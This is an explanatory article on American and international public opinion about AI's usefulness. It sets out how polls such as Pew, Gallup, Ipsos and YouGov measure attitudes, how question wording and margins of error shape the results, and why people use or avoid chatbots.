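# Public opinion on whether AI is useful, and how media and influencer hype shape it

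## What "useful" means and how surveys measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people usually do with their minds, such as writing text, making pictures or reaching decisions. Chatbots brought it to a mass public at the end of 2022, and pollsters have been asking people about it ever since. Most of the good polling comes from the United States. People's opinions of AI come only partly from using it. Much of the rest comes from news reports, advertisements and social media influencers, some of whom AI companies pay. "Useful" can mean several things, so it is hard to judge how much this promotion shapes opinion without first knowing what the polls measure.

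### Helpful to me, good for everyone, worrying

Personal usefulness is a person's judgement that AI helps them with their own tasks or life. Benefit to society is the judgement that AI does, or will do, more good than harm for people in general. People can also feel worried or excited about AI whatever they think of its uses. For example, an accountant might let a chatbot draft her letters, expect the same software to eliminate the junior jobs in her profession, and be more curious than afraid.

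In US polls, people rate AI better for themselves than for society. In October 2026, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked 2,545 US adults about AI's effect on society and, separately, on themselves. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 42% called it good for society and 57% bad, while 50% called it good for themselves and 49% bad. Balara's *How do voters feel about AI?* (2025) reports a similar gap in a Fox News poll of US voters a year earlier, in which half called AI a good thing in day-to-day life but only 37% called it good for society. People also see more risk for society than for individuals. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025, 48.6% rated AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% rated it so for "the average American".

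The gap between what people expect for themselves and for society is widest on jobs. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Such gaps may arise because people judge their own lives from experience and society from what they read and watch. Polls alone cannot establish whether this is the reason, but experiments on media exposure offer stronger evidence.

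People can use AI often without approving of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from the University of Pennsylvania, grouped Americans by how often they had used AI in the past month. Among the heaviest users, 29% expected its impact on the country over ten years to be positive and 29% expected it to be negative. Approval was still more common among heavy users than among people who never used AI, of whom 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one.

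People also have mixed feelings about AI. Quinnipiac University asked about excitement and concern separately, and found that 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited while 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must be both. YouGov (2026) let people tick every feeling that applied to them, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These add up to 139%, so some people must have ticked more than one.

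Some researchers therefore refuse to put good and bad at opposite ends of one scale. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, a thousand each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five countries of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Their subject was support for military AI, but they needed a measure of general attitudes first, and they built two. Four statements covered benefits:

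- AI will bring significant economic growth.
- It will help governments plan and handle crises.
- It will help parties communicate with voters.
- It will help humanity deal with threats to its existence.

Another four statements covered risks: mass unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and a threat to humanity from unchecked development. People rated each statement on a seven-point scale. If the researchers had subtracted risks from benefits to get a single score, someone who strongly agreed with all eight statements would have scored the same as someone who agreed with none.

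Their results suggest that the two scales measure different things. People who saw more benefits in AI were more supportive of its military use, as the researchers had expected. Unexpectedly, so were people who saw more risks. The researchers suspect that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. If perceived risk were simply the opposite of perceived benefit, people who saw more risks would probably have been less supportive. However, all eight statements in the scales concern society, the economy or the state, and none is about whether AI is useful to the person answering.

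### From a company's claim to a survey answer

Hype means claims about what a technology does, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence available at the time, so a claim can be hype and still come true later. A creator, or influencer, is a person who publishes to a following on social media. Paid promotion is content for which the creator receives money, travel, products or access from the party it promotes. A disclosure is a visible statement that content is paid promotion, and a full disclosure also names the sponsor.

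Suppose a company announces that its new model does a week of office work in an hour. A reporter with a morning to write the story frames it by choosing what to emphasize, such as the progress, the jobs at risk, or the absence of any independent test. A creator turns the announcement into a ninety-second video, perhaps paid for by the company, that leaves out the qualifications. Somebody watches half of it, tries the product, gets a decent email with a wrong date in it, and hears a colleague complain about the same problem. Months later, a pollster calls and asks a question with two or three possible answers. Each of these steps can make the original claim more or less convincing, but the pollster controls only the survey question and its answer options.

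### How a few thousand people stand in for a country

A sample of one or two thousand people can represent a whole country if the pollster recruits them at random from the entire population. This is called a probability sample, and it lets the pollster estimate how far off the result may be. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. Pew Research Center (2026), a large American polling organisation, instead keeps a panel that it surveys repeatedly. It recruits the members at random, mostly by post to randomly selected addresses.

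An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards, and who may differ from other people in unmeasured ways. The results can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, recalls an opt-in poll in which one in five adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the question to its own randomly recruited panel, and only 3% of that age group said so. Surveys about AI are a particular concern because people on opt-in panels spend a lot of time online and may be more comfortable with chatbots than other people are.

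Even a random sample ends up unbalanced, because some kinds of people are more likely to respond than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting. If young adults make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, each young adult's answer counts double. Annenberg weights by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. Weighting can correct imbalances only in traits like these, for which census figures exist. An opt-in panel may still have too many people who like gadgets, for example, so weighting does not turn it into a probability sample.

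The margin of error is the pollster's estimate of how far chance alone may have pushed a result from the true figure. At the usual 95% level, about 95 samples in 100 would land within the margin. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which is largest when *p* is one half. For Annenberg's 1,320 respondents that gives 2.7 percentage points. Weighting makes a sample less precise, because a few answers now count for more, and statisticians express the loss as a "design effect", here 1.67. Multiplying by its square root brings the margin to about 3.5 points, which is what Annenberg Public Policy Center reports. Put another way, the 1,320 weighted answers are worth about 790 unweighted ones. For the 213 respondents under 30 the same sum gives nearly 9 points, a good reason for caution with any single poll's figures on the young.

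Small differences often fall within the margin of error, and the margin on the gap between two answers can be twice the margin on either one. With a margin of 2 points per answer, the 15-point gap in the Ipsos question about society is too large to be explained by sampling alone, but the 1-point gap in the question about people personally is too small to show which answer is more common. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Americans expecting a negative impact fell from 42% to 39% between spring and summer 2026, but the plausible range for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change. The margin covers only chance in who gets sampled, not bias from people who never answer or from the way the question is asked.

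### One country, five questions

Roser's comparison, published in November 2026 on the website Our World in Data, is the best available illustration of how much survey results can depend on the question asked. It compares five recent surveys of US adults, all with probability samples and published question wording.

Pew Research Center asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Respondents could choose more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew varied the order of the first two options between respondents, so that neither gained from coming first, and always put "equally" last. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey with Bentley University that asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Annenberg's respondents could rate AI's impact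 on the country over the next ten years as very or somewhat positive, very or somewhat negative, or equal. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked whether AI will do more harm than good or more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, and did not read out a middle answer. Ipsos asked people to rate AI as good or bad for society, on a scale with "extremely" at each end and no middle option.

| Survey (US adults, 2026) | Subject of the question | Sample and dates | Positive | Middle | Negative |
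|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 3,488, mostly online, 22–28 June | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup | Harm and good that AI does | 3,270, online, 4–11 May | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 1,320, online, 16 June–19 July | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | Harm and good in people's day-to-day lives | 1,397, telephone, 19–23 March | 34% | none | 55% |
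| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Good or bad for society | 2,545, online, 9–13 October | 42% | none | 57% |

The remaining respondents, who gave no opinion or skipped the question, made up 11% of Quinnipiac's telephone poll and 8% of Annenberg's, but about 1% of Pew's and Ipsos's.

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, and much of that spread comes from whether a survey offers a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac are the closest pair, since both asked people to weigh harm against good. Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer, and 52% chose it, while 9% chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% chose the positive one. If the two had asked the same question of the same people, removing the middle answer would have moved 25 of Gallup's 52 points to "more good", 16 to "more harm" and 11 to no opinion. This suggests that people in the middle lean towards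 AI, if anything, and that the 9% are not the only Americans with a positive view of it. The estimate is rough because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and the polls were two months apart.

The middle answer does not fully explain the differences between the surveys either. Among people who took a side, the positive share is still only 15% in Pew's survey, compared with 32% in Annenberg's and 42% in Ipsos's. Pew asked about excitement, and people can find a tool useful without being excited about it.

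In all five surveys, more Americans gave a negative answer than a positive one. The ratio is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and about four to three in Ipsos's, and every gap is well outside the margin of error. Strong opinions in the Ipsos survey were also mostly negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% calling it extremely good. Roser had expected the wording to affect the overall result more than it did.

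The polls agree less about subgroups than about the country as a whole. In Pew's survey, 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten were more excited than concerned. When Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, 51% of Republicans chose good and 47% chose bad. Whether a journalist describes Republicans as sceptical of AI therefore depends on which poll they use.

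An agree-or-disagree question can also close the national gap. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% of the 1,000 respondents surveyed in May 2026 agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed, and 27% did neither. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, so wording the statement in AI's favour may have raised the share who agreed. The survey is not among Roser's five, and its result is a reason not to extend "no matter how you ask" to every possible question.

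Changes in question wording can also distort comparisons over time. In 2021 Pew introduced its question with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs"; afterwards it dropped the definition and wrote "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording is unlikely to explain why the share of respondents more concerned than excited has since risen from 37% to 52%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that this share was still 38% in December 2022, after the wording had changed, and rose to 52% by the following summer with no further change to the question.

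Answers also depend on which aspect of AI the pollster names. Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for medical research, by 57% to 16%, but bad for personal privacy, by 69% to 6%. Results also vary with the degree of concern being counted. The autumn edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, 33% told Ipsos there was a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. That is close to the 38% in the Quinnipiac poll who were *very* concerned.

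The five questions cover personal usefulness least well. Four of them are about society, the country or a feeling. Quinnipiac's comes closest because it mentions day-to-day life, and more people gave the negative answer than the positive one, by 55% to 34% in March and 53% to 34% in September. Yet half of Americans told Ipsos in October that AI was good for them personally, and half of voters had told Fox News that it was a good thing in day-to-day life. Quinnipiac's live interviewers used the word "harm" and asked people to predict what AI *will* do, while Ipsos's respondents answered online and judged AI as it is. Any of these differences could explain why the positive share was 16 points higher in the Ipsos poll. To find out which, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

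## What the public says about AI's usefulness

In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether the tools help or hurt them in five parts of their lives. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 US adults, nearly all of whom took part online. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points.

The respondents belong to Pew's randomly recruited panel, but many people drop out before a survey reaches them. Only 12% of those Pew first approached answered its recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of the joiners were still active by February. Of the active members Pew selected for this survey, 87% responded. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%, so the sample relies heavily on weighting. Pew weights for census traits and for how often people use the internet, which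 matters for a survey about chatbots.

### Half of Americans use chatbots, and most users find them helpful

In the February survey, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24% said they do so daily. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The 2024 question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so current use has probably grown by more than 16 points. ChatGPT is the most popular, used by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

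People use chatbots mostly for looking things up and for work. The table shows each use as a share of all adults and of chatbot users.

| Use | All adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
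| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Estimates of how many Americans use "AI" vary because people count more than chatbots. In the same survey, 36% said they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% use chatbots that often. Many of the others may be thinking of the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of adults say they read. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, asked about AI tools in general in March and found that 22% of Americans use them regularly and another 43% have used them, but not regularly. Polls can therefore support the claim that a fifth, a half or two thirds of Americans use AI.

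The same care is needed with the answers about helping and hurting, because Pew asked only chatbot users those questions but published the results both as shares of users and as shares of all adults.

| Effect of chatbots on… | Helps (all adults) | Hurts (all adults) | Helps (users) | Hurts (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How productive they are | 30% | 5% | 61% | 9% |
| How informed they are | 28% | 5% | 58% | 10% |
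| How creative they are | 21% | 11% | 43% | 22% |
| How happy they are | 8% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| Their relationships with other people | 6% | 7% | 13% | 15% |

Thirty per cent of American adults say chatbots make them more productive, 14% say chatbots make no difference, and 5% say chatbots make them less productive. The remaining 51% don't use chatbots, mostly because they aren't interested or are concerned about privacy and accuracy. Among the 49% who do use them, about 61% (0.30 ÷ 0.49) say chatbots help their productivity.

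Most of the 61% see only a small benefit, as 40% of users say chatbots help their productivity a little and 21% say they help a lot. Fewer users enjoy chatbots than find them useful, with 36% enjoying them a great deal or a fair amount and 25% not much or not at all. Users also see less benefit outside of productivity, and over 70% see no effect on their happiness or their relationships. These are all perceived gains, and people can be wrong about how productive they are.

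### Useful today, harmful in twenty years

Pew also asked all 5,119 respondents what impact AI will have over the next 20 years, and their answers were much gloomier. For society, 16% expected a positive impact, 40% a negative one, and 31% equal amounts of both, while 13% were not sure. For themselves, 23% expected a positive impact and 31% a negative one.

Most of the drop from AI's present usefulness to its expected future benefit appears in people's answers about their own future. Subtracting "hurts" from "helps" responses among all adults gives +25 for chatbots' effect on productivity, −8 for AI's future effect on people personally, and −24 for its effect on society. Of the 49-point drop, 33 points therefore fall between today's chatbots and AI's future personal effect, and 16 between its personal effect and its effect on society. The calculation is rough because non-users count as zero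 in the first score, while their answers count fully in the other two. Still, the belief that AI is good for oneself and bad for other people accounts for only part of the drop.

Some of the apparent contradiction in people's views of AI may come from the word "AI" itself. When Pew asked what kind of AI first comes to mind, 29% of people named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and the rest gave a wide range of answers, from search engines to scams. Someone who likes having a chatbot tidy up her emails may picture something quite different when asked about AI in 2046, so she can view the two differently without contradicting herself.

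Non-users are another possible explanation, since they are counted in the forecasts but have no chatbot use to report. In YouGov's March poll, only 4% of people who had seen AI used but never used it expected it to be good for society, while 62% expected it to be bad. Regular users were the only group in which more people expected good effects than bad, by 39% to 26%. But non-users, who make up about 31% of the public, explain only part of the pessimism. If they all shared the views of occasional users, the share of the public expecting good effects would rise from 16% to about 19%, and the share expecting bad effects would fall from 47% to about 43%. The largest group of pessimists, a little under half, is people who have used AI but don't use it regularly. Of the people who use AI this way, 14% expect good effects and 51% expect bad ones.

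Regular use may make people like AI more, but people who already like AI are also more likely to keep using it, and a single poll can't separate the two. Many regular users still worry about AI. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

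A better-supported explanation is that people doubt the gains will be shared. In May 2026, 64% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of these, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society. Among people who thought shared gains were likely, 55% were optimistic. Similarly, 74% of those who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their family depends on were pessimistic, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all.

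Pew's figures by income show the same pattern. Among upper-income adults (family income above about $155,600 a year for a household of three), 66% use chatbots, and more expect AI to be good for them personally (34%) than bad (24%). Among lower-income adults, 41% use chatbots, and only 17% expect AI to be good for them, while 32% expect it to be bad. Yet more upper-income adults expect AI to be bad for society (33%) than good (23%), which makes them the clearest case of a group that is optimistic about AI for themselves but pessimistic about it for the country.

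Distrust of the government and companies probably adds to this. In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The survey also found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In a CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies encourage people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers. People can hold any of these views and still find chatbots useful.

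Most Americans see benefits in AI when pollsters ask about benefits separately from risks. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 84% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 74% of Democrats rated AI at least somewhat beneficial for society. In each group, 84% to 87% also rated it at least somewhat risky. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to compare the two, 25% said the benefits for society outweigh the drawbacks, 36% said the reverse and 20% called them equal.

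News reports can make such results sound better or worse than they are. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) said a plurality of Americans expected AI to affect their own lives positively. It based this on a poll of 1,604 adults by The Economist/YouGov (2026), in which 28% expected a somewhat positive effect, more than chose any other single answer. But 35% expected a negative effect, with 19% choosing somewhat negative and 16% very negative.

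### Concern jumped in 2023 and has stayed high

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped once, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since. The share who are more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

Experience with chatbots can't easily explain the jump. In July 2023, according to Gottfried and colleagues, only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, while the concerned share had just risen by 14 points. Unless nearly all of those users had turned against AI, much of the rise must have come from people who had never tried ChatGPT, the best-known AI product, and knew it only secondhand. Some of them may have used other AI, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that news and conversation mattered more than use at that moment.

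Americans have not become more excited about AI as more of them have used it. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though Pew worded the question differently in 2026. Over the same period, the share who were more excited than concerned about AI went from 10% to 9%.

McClain and Park show that the national figure stayed flat partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. The table gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

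| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Since 2023, concern has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and risen by 13 among adults under 30. The under-30 sample is small enough that chance could produce a difference of 6 or 7 points between two surveys, so the latest rise of 8 points in that group is only just convincing by itself. The group's rise of 16 points since 2024 is much too large to be chance.

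Gallup found a different national pattern. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. It's not obvious why Gallup found a temporary improvement and Pew did not. Pew asks about feelings and Gallup about harm, so people may have thought AI was less harmful for a while without feeling better about it. The two pollsters agree about young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

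Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) compare with the US in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. The comparison is imperfect, because "concerned" and "excited" aren't equally strong words in every language, and people in some countries are more likely to choose a middle answer. But the same chatbots are sold in much of the world, so the comparison is a good reason not to treat American opinion as a universal reaction to the technology.

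### Why young adults use AI more and like it less

Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect harm from AI. In Pew's February survey, 66% of them used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of the oldest group, and 37% expected it to be bad for them personally, compared with 28%.

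Part of the age difference is about certainty. Among people aged 65 and over, 21% were not sure what AI would do to society, compared with 8% of under-30s. Almost identical shares expected a positive impact, at 15% and 14% respectively. Young adults were more likely to have an opinion, and most of the extra opinions were negative.

People often attribute young people's gloom about AI to fear of job losses, and this is partly right. McClain and Park found that 73% of under-30s expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. But people aged 30 to 64 are just as likely to expect this, so a general belief in job losses can't explain why the young are gloomier than they are. Young people may have more at stake, because a 22-year-old can't expect to retire before the worst of the losses, as a 55-year-old can. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of under-30s were very or somewhat worried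 that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults.

Young chatbot users are also more likely than users overall to say chatbots hurt their creativity. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults under 30 said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said they hurt it. Since 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, that 20% is about 30% of young users, compared with 22% of users of all ages. The age groups differ little on productivity.

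Fewer people under 30 now trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup found that the share with at least some trust fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Hearing more about AI doesn't seem, by itself, to turn young people against it. Young adults are the most likely to say they have heard or read a lot about AI (61%, compared with 36% of people 65 and over). But among Americans overall, 29% of those who have heard a lot expect AI to be good for them personally, compared with 17% of those who have heard a little.

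One poll, YouGov's May survey, conflicts with these findings. Adults under 30 were the most optimistic age group about AI's long-term effects on society, at 33%, compared with 19% of people aged 45 to 64. Pessimists still outnumbered optimists among the young. The Pew and Gallup results deserve more weight because both pollsters use random samples, asked the same question each year and found the same trend.

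### Men and women, Republicans and Democrats

Men and women now use chatbots at almost the same rate (50% and 47%), but 35% of men say chatbots help their productivity, compared with 25% of women. Among chatbot users, that is about 70% of men and 53% of women, so the small difference in use doesn't explain the gap. Frequency of use may explain part of it, since 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women. Men are almost evenly split on whether AI will be good (29%) or bad (27%) for them over the next 20 years, while women are more likely to expect it to be bad (33%) than good (17%).

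Republicans and Democrats also use chatbots at the same rate. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a Pew analysis that counts independents with the party they lean towards.

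Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in both AI and the government's ability to regulate it, a reversal since 2024. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Rutgers University found a similar reversal when it asked about confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share with such confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed.

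The most likely reason is that the White House changed hands in January 2025. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and some of that trust seems to have spread to AI. Chatbots did not become more useful to Republicans and less useful to Democrats over those two years, so party loyalty can change what people tell pollsters about AI even when their experience of it hasn't changed.

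The partisan gap in concern about AI depends on how strong a worry the pollster counts. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that nearly everyone in both parties thought AI at least "somewhat" risky, with almost no difference between them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious".

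### A question that AI had already answered

People's judgements of AI also depend on what they think it can do, and its abilities change faster than surveys do. In a one-question US poll dated 21 November 2026, *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), YouGov asked whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. AI had already been doing so for months. In August, OpenAI's models had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one that Gowers, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), said he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

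The day before YouGov's poll, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge released a formal version the same day, in a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone who answered "no" to YouGov was ruling out something that had already happened, and YouGov itself had worded the question as if it were still in the future.

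Other polls suggest that many Americans rate AI's abilities much lower. When YouGov asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Compared with the average college professor, 30% said better and 29% said worse. Gallup asked about specific tasks, such as driving a car or giving medical and financial advice. In 2026, Americans still thought AI was worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, but their opinion is improving slowly. The share who think AI drives worse than people has fallen by 7 points, mostly because more people now think it drives about as well.

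These answers are more reasonable than they may look beside the Riemann hypothesis. Proving theorems is a different skill from driving or giving medical advice, and Gowers wrote in August that even in mathematics, AI was not yet better than all humans at everything. Few people will ever check a proof, but 53% of the University of Wisconsin–Madison's respondents said they had caught a chatbot making things up. It is sensible to use that experience when deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a tax question, but it is a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

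People also would not necessarily like AI more if they thought it was more capable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about the scientific advances AI may bring but worried that it will take jobs. More capable AI gives them reason for both optimism and worry.

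## The reasons people give for using or avoiding AI

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and Pew asked them why in a February 2026 survey. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 2,502 non-users, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. They rated each of five possible reasons as a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

| Reason (US non-users) | Major | Minor |
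|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Worried about what happens to their personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Fear that other people will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The percentages for the major reasons add up to 191%, so the average non-user gave nearly two. Lack of interest may partly result from the other reasons. For example, someone who doubts a chatbot's accuracy and doesn't want to share personal details may well also say she isn't interested.

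Of the reasons people give for avoiding AI, only lack of interest and doubts about accuracy are close to judgements about its usefulness. Someone worried about privacy may think a chatbot would help but decide the risk is too great, and someone who doesn't know how to use one hasn't been able to judge.

Pew's list also omits some reasons, such as moral objections and never having heard of chatbots. In the same survey, 13% of all adults said they had heard nothing about chatbots. If none of those people use them, they make up about a quarter of non-users (13 ÷ 51). Spain's statistics office, INE, includes lack of awareness as an option when it asks about generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other content). Of the people in Spain who had not used such tools in the previous three months, 24.7% said they didn't know the tools existed.

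### No need for it

European statisticians ask people about need, while Pew asks about interest. In Spain, 67.1% of non-users said generative AI was not necessary for them, and Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* gives 64% for the European Union as a whole in 2025. Of all the reasons on these lists, this is the most direct judgement of personal usefulness, but many people give it without having tried the product. They may still be right, since a retired man who writes two letters a year, for example, has little use for a chatbot.

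In the Italian survey *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 222 of the 373 people who didn't use chatbots avoided them by preference or because they saw little use in them. The other 151 didn't know about chatbots or couldn't use them, and 70.2% of this group wanted help with understanding and using the tools. Even among the deliberate non-users, only 31.9% said they had no interest at all in using one in future.

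American non-users seem firmer, although Pew asked only about the next 12 months. Forty per cent said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in that time, 27% said not too likely, and 5% said very or extremely likely.

People who reject "AI" also differ in what they are rejecting. Besides chatbots and robots, the types of AI that first came to mind in Pew's survey included images and videos (7%), virtual assistants (2%) and AI agents (under 0.5%), which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 35% of adults have a smart speaker, which runs a virtual assistant. Medical uses came to mind first for only 1%, although Americans expect AI to do much good in medical research. Another 4% answered with a complaint about AI when asked to name a type of it.

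### Time saved, things explained, mistakes to check

For Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 5,023 US adults rated AI's benefits and risks for society in June 2025 and then gave their main reason in their own words. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), the chapter on those answers, reports that the 25% who saw high benefits most often mentioned efficiency. The 57% who saw high risks most often said that AI erodes human abilities and connections. According to New Space Economy's summary of Pew's figures, 27% of this second group gave that reason, while 18% mentioned inaccurate information.

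The largest interview study comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic first tested an automated interviewer, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals. Then, for one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and improvised follow-ups. Claude also sorted the answers into categories for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026.

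Half of the participants mentioned saving time, and 37% had experienced it themselves. When the interviewer asked why that mattered, many talked about life outside work. An office worker in Colombia valued AI because it left them time to cook with their mother. But 18% said the time savings were an illusion, either because checking the output used up the time saved or because their employers and clients came to expect more.

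A third of participants mentioned learning, nearly all of them from experience. One Indian lawyer who had been afraid of Shakespeare read 15 pages of *Hamlet* with a chatbot putting it into simpler English. Americans give similar reasons for asking chatbots about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that people use them to understand lab results and other information from their doctors and to make their own diagnoses, and that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. Their judgement of its usefulness is weak, because a person who needs help to read a lab result can't easily tell whether the explanation is right.

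Checking for errors reduces the time AI saves. If a report takes an hour to write by hand and five minutes with a chatbot, a user who spends 20 minutes checking it saves 35 minutes, but one who spends an hour looking up every source loses five. In Anthropic's interviews, 37% complained that unreliable answers get in the way of good decisions, and 29% had experienced this themselves, while 22% said AI helps them decide. Lawyers were among the most likely to have encountered such errors but also reported the most actual help with decisions, which suggests that people can know about the errors and still find AI worth using.

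### Why Claude's users can't stand for the public

Anthropic recruited only people who already had an account with it, and only 6% of American adults use Claude. Account holders willing to spend time on an interview probably had stronger feelings about AI than the rest. The interviewer was Anthropic's own product, which may have made some people more polite, and it asked about their hopes before their worries. Anthropic itself warns about the question order and the reliance on active users. By its count, 67% of participants had a positive view of AI overall, and no country fell below 60%. In the Ipsos poll of October 2026, 42% of Americans called AI good for society.

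The worries differ too. In a separate survey for Anthropic (2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, including people who don't use AI. Their most common fear was job losses, at 64%, whereas the Claude users most often raised unreliability, at 27%. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the survey offered a list of 20 harms and people tick more worries than they think of unprompted. YouGov also drew the respondents from its opt-in panel, which makes the survey less reliable than its size suggests.

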